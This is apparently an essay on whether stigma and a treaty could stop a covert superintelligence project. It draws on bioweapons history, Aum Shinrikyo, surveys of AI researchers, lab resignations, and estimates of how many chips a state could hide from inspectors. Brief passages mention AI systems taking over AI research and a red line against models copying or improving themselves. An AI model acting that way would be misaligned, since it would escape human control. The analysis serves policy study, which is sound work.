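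Secrecy prevents people from sharing this kind of skill. Managers who fear exposure scatter their laboratories, restrict who may talk to whom, and choose staff they trust over more capable people. In Iraq's biological programme, the regime replaced professional scientists with loyal members of the ruling party. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks the Biological Weapons Convention did more good than people realise, because it drove programmes into hiding, which made their science worse.

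The Soviet programme is her most important case, because it had plenty of money and staff. It produced a range of weapons based on well-known diseases and made discoveries that proved useful in civilian medicine. But by her account, it failed to produce weapons based on genetically engineered agents in its last 20 years, even though it had expanded for that purpose. She blames political interference, fragmented projects, secrecy and a dysfunctional economy. Some staff also falsified results.

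A ban can't explain all of this, because the programme was inefficient before there was one. She notes that by the 1960s it had achieved about as much as the American programme, despite starting some 20 years earlier. Zilinskas describes how Stalin's purges removed many able microbiologists, including Yakov Fishman, the programme's founder. Lysenko's damage to Soviet genetics may also explain much of the later trouble with genetic engineering.

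Hymans praised Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book but complained that it never clearly defines success. She answered that she meant a weapon able to cause mass casualties, so the American and Soviet programmes succeeded and the other three did not. Hymans also asked how the Soviet programme achieved anything when it was so badly organised. He suggested that its great size and fragmentation may have let scientists avoid interference, whereas Iraqi scientists could not. She replied that Soviet scientists were far from autonomous, and that a few good directors had worked around the system.

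She also doubts that autonomy is enough. South Africa's military let Wouter Basson run its programme as he liked, and she says he used that freedom to enrich himself. Hymans counters that South Africa's small group of scientists did not fail, because the programme supplied weapons for assassinations, which was what its masters mainly wanted.

### Aum Shinrikyo as an employer

Aum Shinrikyo began in the mid-1980s as a Tokyo yoga studio run by Shoko Asahara, and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. It recruited bright university students and graduates, often from elite families, who wanted a more meaningful life, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo*. The ringleaders arrested by police were mostly young scientists, professionals and technicians from the best universities, and the sect's spokesman had worked for Japan's space agency (The Independent's *The Apocalypse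 has been postponed*).

According to Scrapbox's *Aum Shinrikyou religious group*, a personal wiki and so a weak source, Aum's members included Toru Toyoda, who had studied at the University of Tokyo, Kenichi Hirose, who had studied at Waseda, and Masami Tsuchiya, who had studied at Tsukuba. Asahara organised his followers like a government, with ministries and ministers. In 1995 the Los Angeles Times reported in *Police Probe Focuses on Sect's In-House Corps of Elite Scientists* that police had seized computer disks labelled with the name of the sect's "Science and Technology Ministry".

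These people had joined a religion rather than a weapons programme, so the stigma of weapons work did not deter them from joining. Asahara drew them into crime gradually. In 1988 a follower died by accident and the leaders secretly disposed of the body. The next year members killed a man who wanted to leave, and then a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. Bleek argues in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that each crime made the next one easier and made leaving harder, since the members were now criminals themselves. About a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the attacks, while ordinary members staffed the production sites, often without knowing what the sites were for.

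Recruiting through faith gave Asahara obedient staff but limited him to whatever skills his believers had. If 1,000 people in a country of 125 million have a particular skill, a sect of 10,000 would include 0.08 of them on average. Even if the skill were ten times as common among its members as in the population, the sect would probably have either no one with it or one person.

Seiichi Endo, who led Aum's biological work, had a first degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had gone on to doctoral studies in virology, but he had not been trained to work with bacteria, as the sect was trying to do. Aum had millions of dollars and could have bought almost any kind of equipment, but it could not buy years of practice.

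No one in the sect insisted on evidence either. In 1990 members tested their first product on mice, saw no effect, and sprayed it around Tokyo anyway. One member reportedly fell into a tank of it and did not become ill. They later began producing a second agent on a large scale, also with no sign that it worked. Some members also visited the Nikola Tesla archive in Serbia to look for plans for an earthquake machine. Colleagues in an ordinary laboratory would have dismissed that idea, but Aum's scientists worked for a man they believed to be enlightened.

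Secrecy also hindered the sect's weapons work. The sect avoided legitimate suppliers for fear that the police could trace its purchases. In autumn 1990, police arrested three leaders over a land deal, and the others dismantled the weapons laboratories because they expected a raid. The biological work did not resume until 1992. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that the team lost some of its practical skill because it moved from Tokyo to the Mount Fuji area, also for security. None of the biological attacks is known to have harmed anyone.

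The chemical work went better. Tsuchiya was trained for it, and chemistry depends less on practical experience. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, says in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", whereas a suitably trained chemist can follow the recipe. The sect's chemists made mistakes too, an accident shut down their main plant in 1994, and an attempt to hire experienced Russian engineers failed. But their work was still good enough to kill 13 people and injure thousands in the attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, and prosecutors indicted 192 members (*A Pivotal Year*).

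Much of this account depends on *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study led by Danzig. The team interviewed former leaders of the sect, some of them on death row. Apparently nobody had questioned them in detail about the biological work before. The leaders were recalling events from nearly two decades earlier. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the study, says so many things went wrong that any of several could have caused the failure.

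### Four causes of the same poor results

Stigma, secrecy, bad management and a shortage of skilled people can each leave a programme with weak staff and few results for the money spent, and they tend to occur together. The table compares six efforts, and its ratings are rough judgements.

| Effort | Prohibited at the time | Freedom to discuss work inside | Management | Relevant skills available | Result |
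|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | No | High at Los Alamos | Good | Strong | A bomb in about three years |
| American biological programme, to 1969 | No | Fairly high | Poorly coordinated | Strong | Weapons that did not suit the military |
| Soviet biological programme, after 1975 | Yes | Low | Poor | Strong, but behind in genetics | Older types of weapon, not the engineered ones it sought |
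| Iraqi nuclear project, 1981–91 | Yes | Low | Poor | Limited | No bomb |
| Aum's biological work | Yes | Unclear | Poor | Weak | No known victims |
| Aum's chemical work | Yes | Unclear | Poor | Adequate | Killed 13 people on the subway |

The evidence that skill matters is fairly good. Aum's biological and chemical teams had the same leader, money, secrecy and legal risk, so none of these can explain why only the chemists killed people. The remaining explanations are the staff's training and the task's difficulty, which are hard to separate because the same training achieves more on an easier task.

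Bad management alone is enough to spoil a programme. The United States had excellent biologists, and no treaty forbade its biological programme, but the work had low priority, was repeatedly reorganised and lacked unified leadership. Iraq had both bad management and a small technical workforce, and Hymans and Kampani can't tell from that case which did more damage.

The Manhattan Project shows that a programme can be kept secret from outsiders and still do first-rate science, as long as its scientists can talk to one another. Secrecy seems to do most of its harm when it stops people inside the laboratory from sharing information. A ban makes such internal secrecy more likely, because managers who are breaking the law have more reason to distrust their own staff.

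No comparison isolates the effect of stigma on the quality of recruits. That would require two similar programmes, only one of which people condemned. The Soviet biological programme before and after the treaty comes closest, but after the treaty it also grew enormously and took on harder science. Most of its staff were never officially told that they were making weapons, and Aum's staff had joined a religion, so few people in either had a chance to refuse on moral grounds before they started. A ban may well have made these programmes worse by driving them into hiding, but there is much less reason to think it did so by leaving them with inferior scientists.

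### An AI project in an advanced state

Hymans and Michael Chase, another of his reviewers, both thought that future nuclear projects were most likely to succeed in advanced countries. Chase mentioned South Korea and Japan. Neither was writing about AI, but an American or Chinese superintelligence project would also start with many trained people, so the shortage of skill that held back Iraq and Aum would not hinder it much.

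Bad management could affect a secret AI project, since the American biological programme suffered from it even though an advanced state ran it. A covert AI project would escape the outside checks that Kampani considers essential. Unlike Saddam Hussein, however, its managers could run a new model and see within hours whether it was better than the last one. They would find it much harder to tell whether the model was safe, and a leader impatient for results might not want to hear that it wasn't.

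Secrecy would probably hurt a secret superintelligence project more than any other problem, but less than it hurt the biologists. Living organisms change and react to how they are handled, so two laboratories can follow the same instructions and get different results. Code can be copied exactly, so a new employee can run a colleague's program on the first day, and records of earlier experiments show what failed. But people still need experience to guess which ideas are worth testing or why a large training run has gone wrong, and they mostly learn this from one another.

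People have claimed for years that each new tool makes expertise in biology unnecessary, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks they were wrong. Lynn Eden, who introduces the roundtable on her book, asks without answering whether her argument will still hold with newer gene-editing tools. The claim that tools can replace expertise is more convincing for software than for bacteria, but a project that relied on it completely would be taking a risk.

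How much skill a project lost would depend largely on when it started. A government that quietly kept an existing team together when the ban took effect would lose very little, but one that assembled a team of strangers ten years later would face something like the Trident foam problem. Even then, published code and lawful work on permitted models would preserve many of the skills.

If stigma left a state with a team of 150 that averaged the 70th percentile, the project might take longer. It could still succeed if much of the work was running and extending code that better researchers had already written.

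Poor staff can protect outsiders by failing to make a working weapon, but they can also harm them through accidents. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Hymans points out that it might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing towards the town. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that this was an accident and not a working weapon, which is true, but it still endangered the residents. Aum's biologists were incompetent and what they made was harmless, which probably saved many lives. Mediocre researchers who started with a powerful model and good code might make the model more powerful without being able to control it.

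## What AI researchers say and do about work they object to

A covert superintelligence project would have to recruit people who already work in AI, and some of them have had to decide how to respond to work they object to. Since 2018, employees of AI companies have protested against military contracts, signed a public letter about the pace of their own research and, in a few cases, resigned. Two teams have also surveyed researchers and engineers about military work. Both surveys predate ChatGPT, and neither included a question about building superintelligence, but they give a rough idea of how people in AI react to work that many of them think is wrong.

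### Researchers on autonomous weapons

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey emailed in autumn 2019 to 3,030 researchers whose papers had appeared at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 524 (17%) answered at least part of it. Each was asked whether they supported or opposed researchers in their country working on each of two military uses of AI, chosen at random from three, for that country's armed forces or intelligence agencies. One of the three was lethal autonomous weapons, which can pick targets and fire by themselves once a person has switched them on.

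Those who opposed a use then chose from a list of things they might do if their own organisation took it up. The last two columns of the table give these answers as a share of everyone asked about that use.

| Use | People asked | Oppose the work | Would avoid the project | Would resign or threaten to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 306 | 74% | 55% | 31% |
| Surveillance for intelligence agencies | 289 | 41% | 29% | 11% |
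| Military logistics | 281 | 14% | 10% | 2% |

Most of these researchers disapproved of autonomous weapons, and 58% were strongly opposed. Of the 306, 22 (about 7%) supported the work. The same share of the imaginary field of 5,000 would be about 360 people, more than twice the 150 that the project in the earlier example needs. A banned project might attract fewer, because weapons research was legal and some people who supported it might not have volunteered to do it themselves. Still, when a large majority of a profession disapproves of something, the remaining members can be enough to staff a small project.

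The 31% is harder to interpret, because "resign or threaten to resign" was a single answer. Someone who threatens to resign gives up much less than someone who resigns, especially if the employer gives in.

Respondents also had less distinguished publication records, on average, than non-respondents, and were more likely to work in universities. The survey is therefore weaker evidence about the most sought-after researchers. But academic and industry respondents gave almost identical answers about autonomous weapons, which is a little reassuring.

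One result suggests that secrecy itself would put researchers off. When asked about publishing, 84% of respondents said that researchers must always share at least a general description of their methods. A covert project would forbid this, so recruits would have to break a norm that most of them accept, whatever they think of superintelligence.

### Engineers on working for the Pentagon

Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, surveyed people more like the engineers a large project would need. They used LinkedIn to find about 4,000 people with AI skills at American companies and emailed them in spring 2020. Only 160 (4%) replied, so people with strong opinions about the military may be over- or under-represented.

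They asked whether people "generally feel negative, neutral, or positive" about working on an AI project with Defense Department funding. About 38% were positive, nearly 40% were neutral and fewer than a quarter were negative. Zhang and colleagues found much stronger opposition, but this survey asked a milder question, since Defense Department money also pays for basic research.

Aiken and colleagues then ran an experiment in which each person read about one of five contracts that their employer might bid for. 86% were willing to work on predicting extreme weather for American disaster relief, compared with 42% for headsets that would make American soldiers more effective in combat. Only about 20 people read each description, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap is large. The most common response to the combat contracts was to avoid the project quietly. Very few considered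 resigning or speaking out in public.

The attraction of military work that people cited most often was interesting problems, followed by access to unusual resources. Their most common objection was discomfort about how the military would use the results. Far fewer worried about low prestige or what their colleagues would think, although Geoffrey Miller's prediction that stigma could shut down AI research depends mostly on such fears. People may not like to admit that they care about their reputation, and military work in 2020 was nowhere near as disreputable as Miller wanted AI research to become. But if people answered honestly, researchers' own consciences would deter them more than their peers would, and would still deter them in a secret laboratory.

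A researcher's objection to a kind of work can deter him only if he knows what the work is for. Fewer than a third of survey respondents said that they knew, more than half of the time, who was funding their projects. A government would therefore often need to do little to hide its sponsorship of a project from the engineers working on it.

### Google's promise and what became of it

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to develop software that recognises objects in images, and gave Google an 18-month contract. The next year thousands of Google employees signed a letter telling their chief executive that the company should not be in the business of war. Several resigned. Google said it would not renew the contract and promised not to support the use of AI in weapons. In the 2019 survey, 59% of researchers approved of Google's withdrawal and 9% disapproved.

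This is the best example of AI staff changing what their employer does. It also shows how few people need to leave when an employer gives in. A dozen resignations among some 3,000 signatories would be 0.4%, compared with the 31% in the survey who said they would resign or threaten to. Most of the other signatories never had to decide whether to resign.

In 2018 some Microsoft employees asked the company to drop its bid for a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract. Microsoft went ahead and won the contract in October 2019. In 2025 it dismissed several employees over protests against its work for the Israeli military. That September it cut off an Israeli military unit from some of its services, but only after the *Guardian* had reported that the unit was using them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, so it's hard to say how much the staff protests influenced the decision.

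Individual researchers also made promises. In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute published a pledge not to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. The founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, signed it. The pledge had no penalty for breaking it, and it could not bind Google.

Google removed its promise about weapons from its AI principles in February 2025. It later signed a Pentagon deal that, according to Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, had no binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Turner organised a petition that more than 250 employees signed, and sent DeepMind's leaders a 25-page alternative. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026) reports that he then announced in July 2026 that he had resigned. Google says it still opposes using AI in autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight,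 but Turner replies that nothing binds Google to this position.

The 2026 petition had less than a tenth as many signatures as the 2018 one. Turner may simply have asked fewer people, or the norm against military work may have weakened as military contracts became ordinary, much as the Japanese taboo on defence research did. Either way, Google's promise lasted less than seven years, and no war or new law forced the company to abandon it.

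### A letter asking for a way to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to create tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported. They were mainly concerned about AI systems taking over AI research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and two of its other co-founders signed the letter.

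The letter's request was cautious. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a call for the means to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary. The letter says the world may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Its signatories did not promise to stop or refuse anything, whereas the physicists who signed the pledge against the Strategic Defense Initiative promised not to accept its funding.

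Signing was also easy because the employers approved. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)).

Even so, many signatories withheld their names. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list from the first day. Of its 1,134 signatories, 267 were anonymous, nearly a quarter, although several of their own bosses had signed. Some may value their privacy. But if people are this careful about a mild request, few are likely to speak out against a secret government project.

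The list had grown to 1,324 signatures by the time the programmer Willison wrote about it. They are good evidence that worry about AI is respectable inside the companies, but poor evidence that the work is disreputable, because the signatories kept doing it. According to Axios, they explicitly acknowledged that no company was in a position to stop alone.

### The people who left

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving the AI industry. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then a few months at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*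 (2026).

People had left AI companies over safety before. Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February 2026. But most of those who resigned had worked on making AI safe, so their departures did little to slow work on stronger models and may have left the companies less careful. Coxon's case is more relevant because he had the skills a covert project would need on its training team.

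Before he gave up the work, Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, and he found its efforts sincere. He later decided that no company could build such systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek summary of his interview with the *Wall Street Journal*. Leike also moved to Anthropic. Researchers who dislike how one company behaves can usually find another that seems more responsible and is building much the same thing. A ban would remove that option, and some of those who now move between companies would have to choose between leaving the field and working in secret.

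Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI do what people intend, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said of Anthropic that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He stayed in his job. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, points out that this public support from serving staff was new.

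Coxon accepted that his resignation would not slow the race by itself, as Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* noted. He urged other researchers to "call for different conditions", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, but did not ask them to resign.

He had given up some money by leaving before all of his Anthropic shares had vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI. At Stanford in November he called them "blood money" but said he was keeping them because he liked money. People ridiculed him online, and within days he had promised to give their whole value, which may be a fortune, to AI safety organisations (The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026)). This is a small example of stigma working as Miller said it would. Strangers could shame him into promising the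 money because they knew who he was and what he owned, so they could not have done the same to an employee of a secret laboratory.

### Why people build what they fear

Coxon denied that researchers who say their work might kill everybody but keep doing it are insincere. He wrote that executives and senior researchers express their fears in private and tone them down in public. His explanation for why they continue, which the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ translated in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, was that many people at OpenAI had not really taken in the danger. He said people at Anthropic understood it well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He was describing former colleagues he disagreed with, but what Hubinger wrote fits his account.

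If he is right, the companies employ two kinds of people, and a ban would affect them differently. Those who think the danger is exaggerated see little wrong with the work. Under a ban they might fear prison, but they would not feel ashamed of the work unless they changed their minds about the danger. Those who fear superintelligence object strongly to building it, but work on it anyway with the excuse that somebody worse would build it otherwise.

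This evidence can be read as discouraging for advocates of a ban. If people will build something they think has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, stigma seems unlikely to deter them. The more honest participants in the gun-donation experiment had the same kind of excuse, and they usually asked for the immoral job.

But the work is also legal, admired and extremely well paid. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, investors valued it at $1.5 trillion. A researcher there can publish, go to conferences, tell his parents what he does and sign a letter about the risks with his chief executive's approval. A person doesn't have to be brave or unusual to accept such a job. A ban would make the work illegal and remove most of the admiration, and anyone who continued would know that his own profession had agreed to stop.

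The second reading seems right about private companies but only partly right about a state. A government running a covert project could match the pay and award medals in secret, and it would not prosecute its own staff. But it would have trouble replacing public admiration and openness, and the 2019 survey suggests that researchers care about at least openness.

A ban would also weaken the excuse that "somebody worse will build it", which is persuasive today because several companies are plainly trying to. If they had all stopped, and inspectors could show it, a researcher who feared superintelligence would have no reason to build it himself unless he believed that a rival was cheating. What Hubinger and his colleagues do now is therefore a poor guide to how many people would join a covert project, though it shows fairly well what recruiters would tell them. The KGB told Soviet biologists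 much the same thing with no evidence. AI researchers have come to believe it on their own, so they would need less persuading.

Some of the people who accepted this offer would be among the most worried researchers in the field, who thought they were saving the world from a worse project. They might well take more care than someone who joined for the money. They would also be very hard to deter, because they would think the world was wrong to disapprove.

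### American and Chinese researchers

A ban led by the United States and China would need the stigma to take hold in both countries. If it took hold in only one, the other would have more people willing to work on a covert project, and researchers in the first country would know that.

Zhang and colleagues compared respondents by where they took their first degree. The figures below come from groups of 23 to 65 people.

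| Question | First degree in the US | First degree in China |
|---|---|---|
| Support for work on autonomous weapons (−2 to 2) | −1.24 | −0.89 |
| Support for work on surveillance (−2 to 2) | −0.34 | 0.21 |
| Importance of treaties against misuse of autonomous weapons (0 to 3) | 2.41 | 2.57 |
| Importance of making AI safe and aligned with human values (0 to 3) | 2.19 | 2.53 |

Both the Chinese and the American graduates opposed autonomous weapons. The Chinese graduates were less opposed on average, but chance could easily explain the difference in such small groups. They slightly favoured surveillance work, which the Americans opposed, and chance is a less likely explanation for this gap. They also thought treaties and safety at least as important as the Americans did. Nothing in these answers suggests that Chinese researchers are indifferent to the harm AI could do.

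The comparison has a serious flaw because very few respondents did their research in China. Most of the Chinese graduates had moved abroad. They may differ from those who stayed, the people a covert Chinese project would recruit.

The groups also differed in whom they trusted. On a scale from 0 to 3, Chinese graduates gave Chinese technology companies about 1.3 on average, while American graduates gave them about 0.5. Chinese graduates also trusted Western companies more than the Americans did. Researchers working in the United States gave the American military 0.73, less than half of what the American public gave it. People who trust their employer are more likely to believe that a secret project is defensive or that the treaty allows it. Recruiting would therefore be easier in Beijing and harder for the Pentagon, though the neutral and positive answers that Aiken and colleagues received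 suggest that distrust would not cripple the Pentagon's recruiting.

At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, senior Chinese scientists, including Andrew Yao, a winner of computing's Turing Award, joined Western researchers such as Stuart Russell in a statement on red lines for AI. They agreed that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Leading Chinese and Western scientists can therefore endorse the same limit, but their views do not always represent those of engineers in the field.

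Chinese scientists have enforced a norm in biology against one of their own. When He Jiankui announced in November 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin babies, more than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned him within a day or so, and a court later sent him to prison for three years. But he had acted without the government's open support, and condemning him carried little risk, while condemning a secret state project would be far more dangerous.

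American researchers have responded to work they dislike by petitioning their employers, giving interviews and attacking their old companies online. Most of this depends on freedoms that Chinese researchers lack. Chinese researchers can change jobs or quietly avoid a project, as some of the Americans in the 2020 survey said they would, but they can't easily organise. A norm against such work in China would therefore depend more on the government. If the Chinese government sincerely supported a ban, it could probably use universities, funding bodies and the press to spread the stigma faster than the US government could. But it could also cheat by keeping the public stigma in place while privately telling a few hundred people that it did not apply to them.

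Each country's norm also depends on what its researchers believe about the other country. American companies already cite competition from China as a reason to hurry. MPR News describes Anthropic and OpenAI as trying to outpace Chinese rivals, with encouragement from the Trump administration. Chinese researchers can read the same news and see American competition as a reason to hurry. After a ban, regular contact between the two countries' researchers would give each side some independent evidence about whether the other had stopped.

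## How many people a secret superintelligence project would need

A ban can leave a covert project short of staff only if fewer people are willing to join than it needs. The earlier examples assumed that 5,000 people had the necessary skills and that the project needed 150 of them. People who know the field have mostly guessed at the real numbers. Their estimates of how many people are qualified range from fewer than 150 to tens of thousands, depending on which skills they count.

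### How many people have the skills

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) collects several estimates in a post defending its draft treaty. The leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and many people believe a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have a basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure.

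David Luan gave the lowest estimate. He led research and engineering teams at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and was running Amazon's laboratory for general-purpose AI when Heath interviewed him in August 2025 for *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*. Asked how many people in the world could plan the training of a frontier model, Luan said he would trust fewer than 150 with the enormous computing budget it takes. He said another 500 or so would be extremely valuable if they worked alongside enough of the first group.

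Luan was answering off the cuff, and his standard was demanding. A government with no better candidates might trust people he wouldn't. He may also have missed people he had never worked with. In the same interview, he recalled that the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised the world by going straight to models that reason step by step. A team that can surprise the industry may include people an American insider would not have counted.

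The table applies Scher's guess, that effort would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, to groups of different sizes.

| Group | Size | 1% of the group | 10% of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People Luan would trust to lead | 150 at most | 1 or 2 | 15 |
| Those people plus his other valuable contributors | About 650 | 6 or 7 | 65 |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | About 5,000 | 50 | 500 |
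| People who attend top AI conferences | About 70,000 | 700 | 7,000 |

### How many the project would have to hire

Luan's figure of 150 counts such people worldwide, and no single company employs them all. If his 650 leaders and contributors were spread evenly over six laboratories, each would have about 108. A research team of 150 is therefore a plausible size for a covert project, though this excludes the people who keep the data centre running.

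Luan also explained why adding more people doesn't help much. Engineers writing a word processor can divide the job, with one building the save button while another handles online storage. When researchers train a model, any choice can interfere with any other, because they all end up in the same model. He compared a laboratory to a sports team, which would rather have ten of the best players than 100 average ones.

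MIRI's post gives an uncertain gut estimate that fits this view. According to the estimate, algorithms would improve at perhaps a third of the current rate if the top 500 researchers stopped working on frontier AI. Taken literally, and assuming a field of 5,000, this means that the top 500 produce two-thirds of the progress and the other 4,500 produce one-third, so one of the top 500 contributes as much as about 18 of the others. On these numbers, a project that hired 50 of the top researchers would get more done than one that hired 500 of the rest.

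The same guess suggests that refusals by the best researchers would not be enough. Even if all 500 refused, progress in the open field would continue at a third of its old speed. A covert project would be much slower than that, because it would have only a fraction of the remaining 4,500 researchers. But it would start with everything the field had already published.

### Comparing the two numbers

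Scher's own guess, that 1% to 10% would accept, gives 50 to 500 recruits from a field of 5,000 people. A covert project that needs 150 people would need 3% of the field to accept, so the guess doesn't settle whether it would run short of staff.

The calculation is also rough because Scher was estimating total effort rather than the number of people willing to work. Ten people who each work one day a week on a forbidden idea provide as much effort as two full-time employees, but they would be much less useful to a secret laboratory.

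The people willing to join would also live in different countries and might not be willing to work for the same government. If a quarter of them lived in the country running the project, the project would have between 12 and 125 candidates at home, too few for a team of 150. A cartel could in principle recruit anywhere, but it would have to find its recruits without any government's help.

A state can increase the share of its researchers who join a secret project. It can spare recruits the threat of prison, transfer engineers who already work for it, keep a company's team together when the ban takes effect, or order people to take part, though those it forces may withhold effort. Perhaps 10% or 20% of the researchers in such a country would work on the project, even if only 2% of researchers elsewhere would consider it. Nobody has evidence for any of these percentages.

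A secret project seems more likely to run short of leaders than of staff. Suppose it needs at least three people of the kind Luan described. The table gives its chance of finding them if each person decides independently whether to join.

| Share of leaders who would accept | Chance if it can approach all 150 | Chance if it can approach only 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19% | 1% |
| 5% | 98% | 46% |
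| 10% | Almost 100% | 89% |

Strong stigma could therefore leave a project with dozens of good engineers and nobody who knows how to direct them. Leading researchers know each other, so their decisions about joining would not be independent. One who joined might bring two friends, which makes it more likely that a project gets either several leaders or none.

MIRI's author thinks a small field makes a ban easier to enforce. If only 500 people matter, inspectors can make sure none of them are doing forbidden research, which the author says "doesn't look very hard". That seems right for researchers who live openly in cooperating countries. The argument is less reassuring if a government could present its own researchers to inspectors as employees of an approved laboratory.

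The list of important people would also go out of date. Luan said that some of the best researchers had started only three or four years earlier, and that people from physics or quantitative finance become useful very quickly if they work with a few colleagues who have learned from earlier training runs. The draft treaty might last for decades, and a government that kept three experienced leaders could train a new team in a fraction of that time, using recruits who had never worked openly in the field and were unknown to inspectors. A shortage of researchers is therefore more likely to delay a patient state's project by several years than to end it.

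### Whether chips would run out first

A fully staffed project still needs computing power, which Anthropic calls the most important ingredient for developing frontier models. Anthropic was arguing for American limits on chip exports to China at the time, but Luan held a similar view. He thought the way to build a leading laboratory was to give a tiny team a great deal of computing power, and he expected each of the main remaining research problems to require a cluster costing tens of billions of dollars.

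At the 2025 price in MIRI's draft, $10 billion would buy about 320,000 H100 chips, not including buildings or electricity. A government that can afford them will also have enough money for salaries, but it must hide the chips too, which is much harder.

Small experiments would be fairly easy to hide. About half of the innovations in Peter Barnett's study for MIRI took fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 operations in total. If training uses 40% of an H100's roughly 10^15 operations a second, eight H100s could finish that work in under four days. About two-thirds of the innovations took less computing power than the 16 H100s that the treaty would let anyone keep unmonitored. Barnett concludes that chip controls alone would block only about a third of this research.

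Larger tests are a bigger obstacle. Scher cites Gundlach and colleagues, who found that several of the most important innovations give different benefits at small and large scale, so a researcher with eight chips may not be able to tell how valuable an idea is. The MIRI post suggests making it hard to borrow larger machines. Anyone training a model with more than 10^22 operations would have to submit the code, and inspectors would check that it used only methods on an approved list. A secret team could then invent a new method on its own few chips but couldn't test it in a monitored data centre without revealing it.

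The team would need a large hidden cluster instead. MIRI's author guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents might escape monitoring, and that the number would fall as chips wore out. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to do a training run at the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations, and one 100 times larger.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^26 operations |
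|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9 months |
| 500,000 | 83 minutes | 6 days |

These times assume that one project has all the hidden chips in one place and that they work without serious faults. The times depend heavily on how many chips are hidden. With 10,000 chips, a project could easily break the treaty, but each very large run would take most of a year, and a mistake could waste months. With 500,000, it could try one such run a week, though nobody knows how large a run superintelligence would take.

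### An estimate of what a government could hide

The most detailed published estimate of how much computing power a government could hide is in a supplement on covert projects to *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The scenario was published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. The group estimates with 80% confidence that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI-relevant computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating.

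Even a small percentage of the world's chips could be a lot of chips. In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, when the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029. That is 0.25% of the total, and the most that MIRI's author thought might stay hidden anywhere. The longer countries wait to agree to a ban, the more chips there will be, and the more a cheat will get by hiding the same percentage.

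*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, reports that the group expects to locate 98.5% of existing chips. The group calculates that a project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. The 1.5% figure is a fairly pessimistic assumption, since it is slightly above the top of the supplement's range. The group's short explanation for the slow pace is that computing power drives progress and a covert project would have very little of it. The explanation does not include how many researchers the project could hire.

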